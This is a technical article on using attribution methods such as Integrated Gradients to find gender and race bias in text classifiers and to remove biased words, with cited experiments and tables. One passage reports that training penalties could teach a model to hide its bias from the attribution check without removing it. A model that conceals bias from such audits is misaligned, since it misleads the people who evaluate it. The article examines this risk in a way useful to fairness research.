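In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested whether attributions can reveal individual unfair predictions. They studied race, gender and religious bias in classifiers that label online comments as toxic or not. The classifiers were fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa models and two generative language models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3, which were prompted to label the comments.

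They compared 14 variants of nine attribution methods in three steps:

1. **Measure unfairness.** Replace the identity words in a comment ("she", "Muslim") with those of another group and record how much the probability of the predicted label changes. This is the counterfactual measure described earlier, applied to one comment at a time.
2. **Measure reliance.** Compute the attribution of every identity word in the original comment and keep the one with the largest absolute value.
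3. **Correlate the two** across comments, separately for each group and predicted label, and average the absolute correlations.

A high correlation means comments with a large attribution on "she" are also those where swapping "she" would change the output most. The results below are for race, the only type of bias for which Wang and colleagues give exact figures. "Mean" and "L2" are two ways of turning the entries of a token's embedding into one score.

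| Method | BERT, mean | BERT, L2 | Qwen3, mean | Qwen3, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Plain gradient | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| Gradient times input | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.31 |

The L2 norm gave a higher correlation than the mean in every row. On BERT, IG had the highest correlation of the four methods with either kind of score. On Qwen3, the L2 norm of the plain gradient had a higher correlation than IG and needs only one gradient computation. Occlusion reached 0.62 on BERT and 0.27 on Qwen3. Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values by sampling, reached only 0.21 on BERT and 0.02 on Qwen3.

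The mean is the signed sum divided by the number of entries in an embedding. That number is the same for every token, so the signed sum would give exactly the same correlations. The signed sum, which preserves completeness, is therefore worse than the L2 norm at finding unfair predictions. Wang and colleagues think this is because a signed score has to capture the direction of each word's effect as well as its size. Their measure of unfairness has no direction, which may also favour scores without a sign. They tried absolute values only for occlusion, where this changed little (0.66 instead of 0.62 on BERT and 0.26 instead of 0.27 on Qwen3). Absolute values would also be worth trying with the signed sum of IG.

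Wang and colleagues report that the L2 scores and occlusion also generally worked well for gender. But there was less to detect in BERT, where swapping gender words changed the output by only 0.66 percentage points on average, compared with 3.17 points for race.

Anyone who already has a list of identity words can swap them and measure the unfairness directly, without attributions. Attributions are more useful for words that nobody thought to swap, such as "executed" on a résumé. This experiment didn't test such words, so it only indirectly supports using IG to find proxies.

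Wang and colleagues also compared the attributions with Qwen3's own answers when asked whether bias or stereotypes had influenced each of 4,000 predictions. Qwen3 answered yes for 86 of them, but swapping identity words changed those predictions by only 0.065 points on average, compared with 2.59 points for the rest. Flagging the half of the comments with the highest L2 gradient scores worked far better, with an average change of 5.02 points for flagged comments and 0.09 for the others.

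### Choosing the fairest of several models

Wang and colleagues tested whether they could find the fairest version of a classifier by picking the one with the lowest attributions on identity words. They compared seven versions of BERT and four of Qwen3, most of which they had tried to debias. They ranked the versions by average absolute attribution on identity words in a validation set (500 comments for race and gender, 200 for religion), then compared this ranking with one based on unfairness on separate test comments.

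Some attribution methods did well in some cases, but none consistently matched simply measuring unfairness on the validation comments. For Qwen3, those measurements ranked the four versions correctly. The attribution methods were worse than a random ranking at picking the fairest version. They also failed to predict gaps in accuracy or error rates between groups, although measuring those gaps on the validation set did no better than chance either.

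Wang and colleagues suggest that debiasing changes how a model distributes its attributions, so scores from different versions aren't comparable. Raw IG scores are also hard to compare because of completeness: they sum to the difference between the model's outputs for the text and the baseline, which varies from model to model. A classifier that becomes less confident after retraining has a smaller total, so "she" can get a lower score even if its share is unchanged. A drop in the attribution of gendered words after retraining is therefore poor evidence that the new classifier is fairer.

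### Training a model to rely less on identity words

In a third experiment, Wang and colleagues added a penalty on the attributions of identity words to the quantity that training minimises:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha L_{\text{debias}}$$

*L*<sub>task</sub> is the ordinary error, *L*<sub>debias</sub> is the average attribution on the identity words, and *α* sets the strength of the penalty. Five values of *α* from 0.01 to 100 were tried, and the one with the best balance of accuracy and fairness was chosen.

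The results cover only plain gradients, gradient times input, attention and occlusion. IG was excluded because it takes too much time and memory. With 50 steps, it would require 50 gradient computations for every training example, and the software would also have to track how each gradient depends on the model's parameters. DeepLIFT and Kernel SHAP were excluded because they are difficult to differentiate.

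The penalty consistently reduced the gap between groups in false negatives, which are toxic comments the classifier labels harmless. Without it, BERT's gap between comments about women and those about men was 11.98 points. For gender, the penalty also reduced the gap in accuracy, usually with little or no loss of overall accuracy. Gradient times input with the L2 norm and the attention-based methods gave the most reliable results.

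Other debiasing methods had more mixed effects. Training BERT on copies with swapped identity words cut the average effect of swapping race words from 3.17 to 0.50 points, but raised the gap in false negatives from 10.04 to 18.45. The comparison somewhat favors the penalty because the researchers chose a separate model for each fairness measure, so improvements on two measures may come from different models.

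Penalising attributions could also teach a model to hide its bias from the attribution method instead of removing it. To check, Wang and colleagues repeated the first experiment on versions of BERT that they had debiased for race. Occlusion and most L2 scores still picked out the predictions that changed when the researchers swapped identity words. But IG became worse at this after gradient-based debiasing, even with the L2 norm.

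They don't explain why. The penalty may flatten the gradient only at real comments, while IG also collects gradients from points between the baseline and the comment. The model may still react to "she" at those points, where its behaviour doesn't affect actual predictions. Whatever the reason, IG is a poor choice for checking a classifier after this kind of training.

### Agreement with human annotators

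Another way to evaluate attributions is to compare them with words that people choose. *Detecting Gender Stereotypical Language using Model-agnostic and Model-specific Explanations* (Jeyaraj and Delany, 2025) does this for a BERT classifier that detects gender stereotypes in short texts. Jeyaraj and Delany took the texts that the classifier had correctly labelled as stereotypes and had three crowd workers highlight the words that made each one a stereotype. Discarding careless work left 1,371 texts.

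For each method, they tuned a threshold and counted the words scoring above it as influential. They then used the overlap measure *J*, introduced earlier, to compare these words with the ones that at least two annotators had chosen.

| Method | Overlap with annotators | Overlap with IG |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 32.4% | 66.9% |
| IG | 36.5% | – |
| SHAP | 37.6% | 95.1% |
| Attention | 37.9% | 95.9% |

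The methods agreed with the annotators about equally, and IG, SHAP and attention selected almost the same words. Such close agreement is unusual for attribution methods, and the thresholds may explain it. If the thresholds were so low that most words passed, the methods would select nearly the same words even if their scores differed. The overlap with annotators would also be similar to the figures in the table. For example, if a text has six scored words and annotators highlighted two of them, selecting all six gives an overlap of 33%. Consistent with this explanation, the annotators chose fewer words per text than any of the methods.

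Combining several methods raised the best overlap only from 37.9% to 38.2%. Restricting the comparison to words that all three annotators chose lowered the overlap to between 11.7% and 26.2%. Only 540 texts contained such words, and four of these words ("woman", "men", "man" and "male") made up 84% of all the choices.

The methods rarely selected pronouns, which Jeyaraj and Delany found interesting. This is probably because they didn't score stopwords, very common words that software often filters out, and standard stopword lists include "he", "she" and "her". A developer who applies the same filter before looking for gendered words would miss the most obvious ones.

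An attribution can agree perfectly with annotators and still be incorrect. Researchers call agreement with people plausibility, and they call the degree to which an attribution reflects what the model relies on faithfulness. For Amazon's recruiting tool, a faithful attribution would give "executed" a high score, although few people would highlight the word as a sign of gender. An attribution that highlighted "women's" and ignored "executed" would look more sensible to most people but hide part of the bias.

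Jeyaraj and Delany's other results show that agreement between IG and human annotators depends heavily on the task. Their overlap was 54% for hate speech, where slurs and threats stand out, but only 12% for positive film reviews and 8% for negative ones. The annotators also disagreed with each other most about positive reviews. Much of the difference between tasks probably comes from how obvious the relevant words are to people, since it seems unlikely that IG is several times more faithful on hate speech than on film reviews.

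Common tests of faithfulness delete words instead of relying on human judgement. Besides comprehensiveness, described earlier, researchers often use sufficiency, which measures how far the prediction drops when only the highest-scoring words remain. But these tests don't identify the best method for finding bias either. In the race experiment by Wang and colleagues, the mean version of IG scored higher on comprehensiveness than the L2 version on BERT (10.68 against 4.81), even though the L2 version was better at finding unfair predictions. The deletion tests cover all the words in a text, while the search for bias depends only on the scores of a few.

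### Preferences for certain words and positions

An attribution method can also favour some words or positions regardless of what the model has learned. To look for such preferences, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, fine-tuned BERT and the more recent ModernBERT on random sequences of 20 tokens, such as periods and commas. They labelled the sequences at random, so the labels could not be predicted. They trained each model ten times with different random starting values and, as expected, the models did no better than guessing.

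Since no token or position was informative, the highest-scoring token should have been equally likely to appear anywhere in the sequence. On a scale of unevenness from 0 (perfectly even) to 1, the plain gradient scored 0.53 for BERT on periods and commas. On ModernBERT, its highest scores were strongly skewed towards the start of the text.

IG scored 0.11 on the same BERT test, the lowest of the six methods. Kamp and colleagues separately list a version of IG "multiplied by the input", which scored 0.31. This version is probably closer to what most developers use, because the standard formula already multiplies by the difference between input and baseline. IG also somewhat favored particular tokens, choosing periods more often than commas with ModernBERT.

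In a second experiment, Kamp and colleagues used real sentences and tested models that had learned almost perfectly to detect whether a text describes causes and effects. Each text contained three sentences, which they arranged in all six possible orders. If the wording alone determined the attributions, the highest-scoring word would come from the first, second and third sentence equally often. BERT's attributions leaned slightly towards the last sentence, and IG was the most uneven method for texts with causal statements. On ModernBERT, IG's top words included sensible choices like "change", but also punctuation, determiners such as "the", and topic words like "climate".

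The preferences depended on the method, the model and the random starting values. Methods that differed most from the others tended to be the most uneven, so a word that only one method ranks highly deserves some suspicion. On the random data, deleting words made little difference because the model had learned nothing. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness were therefore close to zero for every method and didn't reveal the plain gradient's preference.

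Preferences like these would distort a removal list. Suppose "children" and "captain" both have a true average influence of 0.03, and the cut-off for the list is 0.05. If biographies usually mention children in the last sentence, and the method adds 0.03 to words there, "children" gets 0.06 and goes on the list, while "captain", which usually appears earlier, stays off. Averaging over more biographies would reduce random errors but not this one, because it always goes in the same direction. It would also be easy to miss, because "children" looks like a reasonable candidate.

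A tendency to favor punctuation or function words is easier to spot. This tendency may be one reason Kumar and colleagues found so many of them among the words their algorithm flagged in job advertisements.

Developers can adapt both experiments to their own classifiers. They can train a copy of the model on the same biographies with shuffled labels and compute its attributions the same way. Words that rank highly in both the real model and the copy may do so because of the attribution method. Ranks are safer to compare than raw scores, because a model trained on shuffled labels should give nearly the same output for every text, which leaves little total attribution to divide among the words. To check for position effects, developers can reorder the sentences in a sample of biographies and see whether the candidate words' scores change.

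### Choosing a method and a score

For a fine-tuned classifier such as BERT, these results support using IG to suggest candidate words, as long as the candidates are confirmed in some other way. It makes sense to save both the L2 norm and the signed sum for each token, since the same computation produces both. The L2 norm is better for ranking words and finding suspicious predictions, while the signed sum gives the direction of a word's effect. If a word has a large L2 norm but a signed sum near zero, a developer can mask it in some texts to see which way the output moves.

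For a language model that answers a prompt, the L2 norm of the plain gradient is a better starting point because of its results on Qwen3 and because it needs much less computation. Occlusion is a useful second check for both kinds of model. It had the highest correlation with unfairness on BERT and still worked after debiasing, but it misses words that can substitute for each other, such as "she" and "nursing" in the earlier example.

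Scoring phrases as well as single words should also make the list less dependent on the attribution method. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, in *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, found that attribution methods systematically select different classes of words, but that the differences shrink when phrases are compared instead. For example, one method may score "breast" highest and another "cancer", but both select the phrase "breast cancer".

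## Ways to take away a word's influence

Once a developer has a list of candidate words, the simplest way to stop the classifier from using them is to delete them. The developer could also hide or replace them, balance them out with extra training texts, or leave them in and train the classifier to ignore them.

Take an invented sentence from a surgeon's biography, and suppose the list contains "she", "waitress" and "air", the last because of "air force".

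| Method | Text the classifier receives |
|---|---|
| None | She worked as a waitress, joined the air force and now operates on children. |
| Deletion | worked as a, joined the force and now operates on children. |
| Mask token (shown as a blank) | ____ worked as a ____, joined the ____ force and now operates on children. |
| Neutral substitute | They worked as a server, joined the military and now operate on children. |
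| Phrase removal, for "air" only | She worked as a waitress and now operates on children. |
| Gender swap | The original, plus: He worked as a waiter, joined the air force and now operates on children. |
| Training penalty | She worked as a waitress, joined the air force and now operates on children. |

### Deletion

After deletion the classifier can't respond to the word itself, but the remaining text may still reveal what was there. "Worked as a" followed by a comma shows that a job title is missing. If the list of deleted words contains "waitress" but not "waiter", men's biographies keep their title, so a missing title suggests a woman. Deletion can also change the meaning. Without "air", a surgeon who "joined the air force" becomes one who "joined the force", which usually means the police.

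Deletion also produces text unlike BERT's pretraining data, which consisted of ordinary sentences with some words masked. Deleting a word moves the later words forward, so words that were apart become neighbours. In an example from *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision* (2022), deleting "is" raised the attention between the words on either side to 0.12. Replacing "is" with the unknown-word token, which keeps the other words in place, raised that attention only to 0.08.

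Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that a model's response to such inputs depends partly on chance. For example, if someone trains BERT to label single words as positive or negative, no training example contains a mask token, so the label it gives a mask depends largely on things like the random starting values. Their remedy is to add a copy of every training text that keeps a random 5% to 50% of its tokens, which lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points on average across six datasets. Retraining on biographies with the listed words removed should help in the same way, but an existing classifier has no chance to adapt if the words are removed only from its inputs.

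Deleting a single token usually does little damage. *Double Trouble* (2021) found that this lowered accuracy by only about 1 to 4 points on three tasks, with little effect where the texts were long. But a removal list may delete dozens of words from one biography, and *Robust Infidelity* (2023) found that masking more of a text's tokens moved it further from the original dataset.

Heavy deletion can also push a model towards one answer. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) removed the nouns from tests that ask whether one statement follows from another. Without them, Muse Glimmer 30B gave the same answer to 96–99% of the questions in three datasets, and Qwen3.8-27B did so for 90% in one of them. With complete texts, the most frequent answer made up 51–64% of responses. Correcting for this preference recovered up to 10 points of accuracy, so part of the loss came from a shifted threshold and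 not from missing information. An occupation classifier might default to "professor" when a biography is missing too many words. A developer who sees accuracy drop should therefore check whether the model now predicts one occupation much more often.

### Graded deletion in clinical notes

Minot and colleagues tested the effect of deleting progressively more words from their intensive-care notes. They went down their list of words ranked by rank-turbulence divergence and replaced each with a space. The first level removed 10% of the total divergence, the next 20%, and so on. At each level they trained classifiers to predict the patient's gender and each of the ten most common diagnoses.

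Deleting the first 268 words lowered the gender classifier's score from above 0.9 to about 0.2, where 0 is no better than guessing. Deleting more words had much less effect until about 80% of the divergence was gone, when the score reached roughly zero.

Most diagnosis classifiers kept most of their performance. For atrial fibrillation, the score for male patients was 0.48 both before and after the first level of deletion. Six of the ten classifiers showed no noteworthy loss until deletion had removed about 80% of the divergence. At the strongest level compared, most had lost between 5% and 40% of their original score. Only the classifier for urinary tract infections lost all its predictive power. Its score had started at just 0.2, and Minot and colleagues suggest that anatomical differences between the sexes may also have contributed. Urinary tract infection was the only one of the ten diagnoses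 with more female than male patients.

These results support removing a short list first, since notes kept roughly their original length up to the 30% level but many became drastically shorter after that. But the figure of 0.2 may be too optimistic, since a classifier can recover gender with longer training. In the test with 20 hand-picked words, longer training raised the score of a classifier based on Clinical BERT from 0.00 to 0.56. Minot and colleagues also removed the words from the whole collection before splitting it into training and test sets, so the list was fitted partly to the notes they tested it on. The same list would probably hide gender less well in notes from another hospital.

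### Masks and visible gaps

A mask token keeps the other words in their places, and BERT was pretrained with it. But *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision* points out that BERT learned to fill masks with words that fit the context. In "joined the ____ force", the context strongly suggests "air", so masking that word hides very little. The paper recommends the unknown-word token instead, because BERT hasn't learned to predict a word in its place.

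A developer has to mask a word in the text before the model reads it. BERT mixes information between words, so blanking out a word's representation afterwards leaves traces of it in the representations of its neighbours. *Reliability-Aware Multimodal Sentiment Prediction Under Local Modality Missingness* (2026) compared this late masking with actually deleting the same words, and found only weak agreement in how the predicted probabilities changed.

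A visible gap can also become a signal in its own right. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) showed that the pattern of masked positions alone can give away the class, whatever was behind the masks. Suppose that most of the words on a removal list are typical of women, so that 60% of women's biographies contain a mask and 30% of men's do. With equal numbers of men and women, a biography with a mask belongs to a woman two times in three:

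$$\frac{0.6}{0.6 + 0.3} = 0.67$$

A retrained classifier can learn this and may end up treating the mask much as it used to treat the hidden words. Masking both members of each pair, such as "waiter" and "waitress", removes the most obvious difference. Comparing how many masks men's and women's biographies contain is also worthwhile. Deleting the words makes the gaps less conspicuous, but broken grammar can still reveal them.

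### Neutral substitutes

A neutral substitute avoids most of the problems with damaged text, because a sentence like "They worked as a server" reads like ordinary English. But the substitute can still reveal gender, as "performer" did in the texts that Saran and George neutralised. In the example sentence, "military" would probably still suggest a man.

Somebody also has to choose the substitutes. *From 'Showgirls' to 'Performers'* (2024) uses a list compiled by hand because no official one exists. Changing "-man" to "-person" works for "chairman" but not for "fireman", which becomes "firefighter", or "crewman", which becomes "crew member".

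Small mistakes in such a list can bring gender back. The list in *They, Them, Theirs* (2021) turns "policeman" into "police officer" but "policewoman" into the plural "police officers", presumably by accident. Applied literally, it would turn "she was a policewoman" into a sentence containing "a police officers", an error that a classifier could easily learn to associate with women. The paper's rewriting system is also meant only for sentences about one person. If the surgeon's biography mentions a husband, "they" could refer to the surgeon, the husband or both.

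Names cause similar trouble because the software that Saran and George used to find them often missed names with several parts or from non-Western cultures. People with such names would get less protection. When the software found no name, Saran and George replaced the first two words of the text, which works only if the text begins with the name.

A model can rewrite the text instead. *Detect and Perturb* (2021) trains BERT to predict a sensitive attribute, masks the tokens that get the most attention, and then generates a neutral version of the text. This is similar to using a removal list, except that the method selects tokens separately for each text. Such systems often fail to preserve the original meaning, and a biography with an invented fact could be worse than one with missing words.

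### Phrases and swapped copies

Deleting the whole phrase "joined the air force" keeps the sentence grammatical and leaves "air" in other contexts, but it also removes the surgeon's military service, which may be relevant to the job. The developer still has to treat "she" and "waitress" in some other way.

In swapping, the developer keeps every biography and adds a copy with its gender terms reversed and its occupation label unchanged. In the combined data, "he" and "she" occur equally often with each occupation, so neither helps the classifier predict the label. Swapping doubles the training text and produces some unlikely biographies, such as one of a man who has had a hysterectomy.

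The swap also has to account for grammar. *Deep Learning on a Healthy Data Diet* (2022) turns "he explained the situation to her" into "she explained the situation to him", but "her" has to become "his" in "her patients". Chen and colleagues could use simple two-way swaps for "he" and "she", "himself" and "herself", and "mr" and "ms".

Swapping does much less to reduce the influence of proxies. Both copies of the surgeon's biography contain "air force" with the label "surgeon", so the phrase predicts that label as well as it did before. The same goes for "ballet" in biographies of people who aren't surgeons. This probably explains why swapped copies alone didn't significantly reduce the TPR gap in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

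### Penalising the attribution

Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, left the text intact and used IG during training. Developers choose a target attribution for certain words, and the training procedure penalises the model for missing it:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_{c}\sum_{i} \left(a_i^c - t_i^c\right)^2$$

Here *a*ᵢᶜ is the IG score of token *i* for category *c*, *t*ᵢᶜ is its target, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. They set the target to zero for identity words such as "gay" and to the token's own score for every other token, so the other tokens added nothing to the penalty. Because the classifier only had to tell toxic comments from harmless ones, they applied the penalty only to scores for the toxic category.

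They settled on a *λ* of one million. At that strength, an attribution of just 0.01 on an identity word adds 100 to the loss, so training pushes the attribution strongly towards zero. The average attribution of "gay" fell from 0.272 to 0.000. The ordinary model gave "I am gay" a toxicity score of 0.915 and "I am straight" 0.085, while the penalised model gave them 0.141 and 0.144.

Liu and Avci trained a small neural network on 95,692 Wikipedia comments and compared the penalty with replacing all identity words with a single special token. They tested the models on real comments and on templates such as "Being ... is wonderful", filled in with different identity words.

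| Training method | F1, real comments | AUC, templates | False positive difference | False negative difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.728 | 0.885 | 2.77 | 3.51 |
| One token for all identity words | 0.607 | 0.930 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| IG penalty | 0.752 | 0.952 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

AUC is the chance that a toxic sentence gets a higher score than a harmless one. The last two columns add up how far the error rate for each identity word differs from the overall rate. The zeros for replacement are guaranteed, because sentences from the same template become identical once the identity word is replaced. The penalty came very close to zero without the loss of F1 on real comments that replacement caused. Liu and Avci suggest that replacement removes information the model could use, while the penalty only discourages its use. Wang and colleagues also balanced fairness and accuracy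 well with penalties on other kinds of attribution.

The penalty increased training time from one minute to 30, or to six with 10 IG steps instead of 50. The model also learned to ignore an identity word even when someone uses it as an insult. Someone still has to supply the list of words. Liu and Avci left finding problematic terms automatically to future work, and one way to do it would be to take candidates from a gender classifier.

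In the surgeon's sentence, the penalty would discourage the classifier from using "she" and "waitress", but the classifier could instead rely on any proxy missing from the list. Reducing a word's attribution to zero also guarantees less than removing the word, which could still affect the prediction if the positive and negative entries in its signed sum cancel.

### Using gendered words only where they are needed

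A penalty with a target of zero treats every listed word alike, whether or not the prediction depends on it. He, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Bias Exposure for Fair Interpretable Predictions*, wanted a classifier to avoid gendered words when other evidence is sufficient and to use as few as possible otherwise. In their example, "He is a congressman and he is good at singing", hiding the gendered words, including "congressman", may lead the classifier to conclude that the man is a singer. By contrast, the classifier doesn't need the word "professor", which predicted gender in their data, when a biography also mentions "NYU" and "teaches".

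Their method has two parts, each consisting of a selector that picks words from the text and a predictor that sees only those words. They first train one pair to predict gender and then keep it fixed. The other pair learns to predict the occupation. In both pairs, each word gets an "energy" based on its probability *p* of being selected:

$$e = -\log(1 - p)$$

A word with a 10% chance of selection has an energy of 0.11, and one with a 90% chance has 2.30. If a word's gender energy *e*ᵇ exceeds a threshold *A*, the occupation model pays a penalty:

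$$D = e^{t} + (e^{b} - A)$$

where *e*ᵗ is the word's energy in the occupation model. Below the threshold, *D* is zero. Suppose *A* is 1, and the gender model selects "waitress" 95% of the time, which gives it an energy of 3.0. If the occupation model selects it 60% of the time, the penalty is 0.92 + 2.0, or about 2.9. Lowering that to 10% reduces the penalty to 2.1. The word "operates", with a gender energy of perhaps 0.2, costs nothing. The occupation model therefore keeps a gendered word only if losing it would hurt the prediction more than the penalty does.

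Because the gender model is fixed, the second term in the formula doesn't change during training, so the model can reduce the penalty only by changing *e*ᵗ. The penalty therefore pushes the model away from a word barely over the threshold as strongly as from "she". The choice of *A* largely determines which words the model stops using.

On Bias in Bios, He and colleagues got these results:

| Version | Occupation accuracy | Gender F1 | TPR gap (root mean square) |
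|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 81.3% | 0.984 | 18.4 points |
| Trained to make a gender classifier fail | 36.1% | 0.358 | 5.7 points |
| Penalty on gendered words | 79.6% | 0.375 | 5.4 points |

The penalty cut the gap by more than two thirds and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points, while using about 65% of the tokens. Applying the same constraint only after training, to rerank the words, lowered accuracy to 70%. The model evidently needs to learn to rely on the replacements while the gendered words lose weight. The TPR gap is stronger evidence than the F1 score, since a gender classifier trained afresh on the selected words might find more gender information than the F1 score suggests. Even so, the result is encouraging for the idea behind a removal list, because it shows that much of the gendered wording in these biographies isn't needed to identify the occupation.

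### Erasing gender from internal representations

Much recent work edits the numbers that a model computes from the words, instead of the words themselves. Early methods, such as INLP and LEACE, remove directions in those numbers that help a linear classifier predict gender, but more flexible classifiers can often recover gender from what is left. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) tested earlier methods on Bias in Bios with a fine-tuned BERT, and even the best of them left gender 14 points more predictable than chance. The paper's own method, Obliviator, reduces the statistical dependence on gender over many small steps, and it brought gender's predictability close to chance.

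Removing the last traces of gender can greatly reduce accuracy on the main task. In one set of results in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), a milder setting left gender accuracy at 56.8% and occupation accuracy at 68.5%. The strongest setting lowered gender accuracy by another 2.8 points, to 54.0%, but also lowered occupation accuracy by 14.3 points.

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, reduced this cost considerably. Their method trains an encoder to produce a new representation *z* from the original *x*, and a decoder to rebuild *x* from *z* and the person's gender *c*:

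$$L = \lVert x - d(z, c)\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{HSIC}(z, c)$$

HSIC measures statistical dependence. Since the decoder receives gender separately, *z* only needs to contain everything else. With BERT, this method kept occupation accuracy at about 74% when gender accuracy was around 56%, close to chance. At the same gender accuracy, Obliviator kept occupation accuracy at about 61% with occupation labels and 56% without them.

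Simai and colleagues caution that erasure does not guarantee fairness. Their theory assumes that gender is independent of everything worth keeping, which isn't true of occupations. If a representation contains no trace of gender, any classifier that uses it must predict "nurse" equally often for men and women. Suppose 10% of the women and 1% of the men in a dataset are nurses. The classifier must then miss most of the women who are nurses, wrongly label many men as nurses, or do some of both.

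Most of these methods need each person's gender during training. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes*, used people's descriptions of themselves instead. On data from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, they removed the directions that vary most closely with users' profile texts. This sometimes reduced disparities between groups more than erasure with explicit labels did, though it could lower accuracy. An employer that doesn't record applicants' gender might find this useful, but a profile also describes skills and qualifications, which the method could also erase.

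IG can also be applied to neurons inside the model instead of words. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* gives a language model prompts like "The gender of this sensitive person is" and uses IG to find which neurons feeding the last layer contribute most to a confident answer. It then fixes those neurons at a constant value, which requires no retraining or changes to users' prompts.

These methods can catch gender information that a word list may miss because it is spread over many words or depends on their combination. But an employer can read a word list and object that "air force" belongs in a surgeon's biography. It is much harder to raise such an objection to the removal of a direction in BERT's 768-number representation.

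## How the loop of removal and retraining works

However a developer takes a word out of the text, a classifier trained on what remains can pick up another word that carries the same information. The developer therefore has to retrain, measure the bias again and look for the words that have taken over. The full procedure has ten steps:

1. Divide the texts into four sets, for training, choosing words, checking progress and a final test. Decide in advance how much accuracy the classifier may lose.
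2. Train the task classifier, and train a gender classifier on the same texts.
3. Measure task accuracy, TPR gaps and gender leakage on the checking set.
4. Compute IG scores for both classifiers on the texts set aside for choosing words.
5. Combine the scores into a ranking of words.
6. Have reviewers go through the top of the ranking and strike out words that are a legitimate basis for the decision.
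7. Remove the approved words from every text in all four sets.
8. Retrain both classifiers on the edited texts, from the same starting weights as in step 2.
9. Measure everything in step 3 again.
10. Stop, or go back to step 4 with the new classifiers. After the last round, run the final test once.

Each round, a classifier built on BERT starts from the pretrained model's weights and a new final layer. Continuing to train the previous round's classifier would be quicker, but that classifier was trained on texts that still contained "she" and may retain some of what it learned from them. The extra training could also change the TPR gap by itself, making the rounds hard to compare.

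The counterfactual measure is no use for steering the loop, because scrubbing alone brings it to zero.

### Why one pass is not enough

In an invented set of 50 texts about women and 50 about men, "she" occurs in all the texts about women, "her" in 45 of them and "husband" in 15. None of these words occurs in the texts about men, and no other word is related to gender. The simplest gender classifier checks for one word and predicts "woman" if the word is present.

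| Words removed so far | Best remaining word | Women recognised | Men recognised | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | she | 50 | 50 | 100% |
| she | her | 45 | 50 | 95% |
| she, her | husband | 15 | 50 | 65% |
| she, her, husband | none | – | – | 50% |

The classifier that looks for "she" makes no mistakes, so training doesn't teach it anything about "her" or "husband". IG correctly gives both words a score of zero, because this classifier doesn't use them. But a developer who removes only the words with high scores will remove "she" and leave gender 95% predictable.

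A real classifier might divide its weight between "she" and "her", and IG would then find both in the first round. That depends on the training run, so the developer can't count on it. The table may also understate how much gender information remains. If the five women without "her" are all among the 15 with "husband", a classifier that predicts "woman" when either word appears would still be correct every time after "she" is removed. Step 3 therefore measures leakage with a trained classifier rather than with the best single word.

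Researchers who edit a model's internal representations face the same problem. In *Shielded Representations*, Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023) repeatedly train a classifier to predict gender or race and then alter the representations so that this classifier no longer can.

### Why editing the input is not enough

Suppose the developer deletes "she" from the 100 texts but keeps the old classifier. Because no text contains "she" anymore, the classifier labels every text as a man's and is right half the time. The texts seem to no longer reveal gender, although a retrained classifier would get 95% right.

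Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how misleading such a test can be. They wanted to know whether attribution methods really find the most important parts of an image. Their procedure, called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), blanks out the highest-scoring pixels in both the training and test images, trains new models from scratch and measures how far accuracy falls. The more important the pixels were, the further it should fall. For comparison, the researchers also blanked out pixels at random. They trained five models for each condition, and got these results on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs:

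| Pixels removed | Retrained? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.68% |
| Random 90% | no | 0.5% |
| Random 90% | yes | 63.53% |
| 90% with the highest IG scores | yes | 68.20% |
| 90% with the highest scores from a squared, averaged version of IG | yes | 29.41% |

Removing a random 90% of the pixels made the model useless without retraining, but a retrained model kept most of its accuracy. So nearly all of the drop without retraining came from the images looking unfamiliar, not from missing information.

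Removing the pixels that IG rated highest reduced accuracy less than removing pixels at random, and the same happened on the two other image collections, at every level of removal. IG did slightly better than chance when the researchers squared the scores before ranking them, so that strongly negative scores also counted as important. This fits the finding on toxic comments that unsigned scores were better at revealing unfair predictions. The method in the last row of the table also averages the squared scores over 15 noisy copies of each image. Hooker and colleagues observed that this version tends to remove whole objects, while plain IG removes pixels scattered over the picture.

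I would be wrong to read this as a verdict on words, and there are two reasons for caution.

Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so a photograph with scattered pixels removed is still recognisable, but the words around a missing pronoun in a biography are not near-copies of it. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports that ROAR is persistently biased towards blurry attributions, which would make the averaged version score better than it should.

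### Fresh attributions or the first list

ROAR computes the scores once, from the original model, so redundant information can distort its results. In a film review that reads "The movie is great. I really liked it", a model may rely on "great" and ignore "liked", and an accurate attribution then gives "liked" a low score. After "great" is removed, a retrained model uses "liked" and stays accurate, which makes the attribution method look worse than it is.

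*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) dealt with this by computing new scores after every retraining. Its method, Recursive ROAR, masks the 10% of tokens with the highest scores in each text, retrains, scores the remaining tokens with the new model, masks another 10%, and so on. This is close to the debiasing loop, except that Recursive ROAR is used to judge an attribution method by how fast accuracy falls, while the loop is meant to remove gender information and keep task accuracy.

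They summarised each method's results in one number:

$$\mathrm{RACU} = \frac{\text{area between the random curve and the method's curve}}{\text{area between the random curve and the fully masked level}}$$

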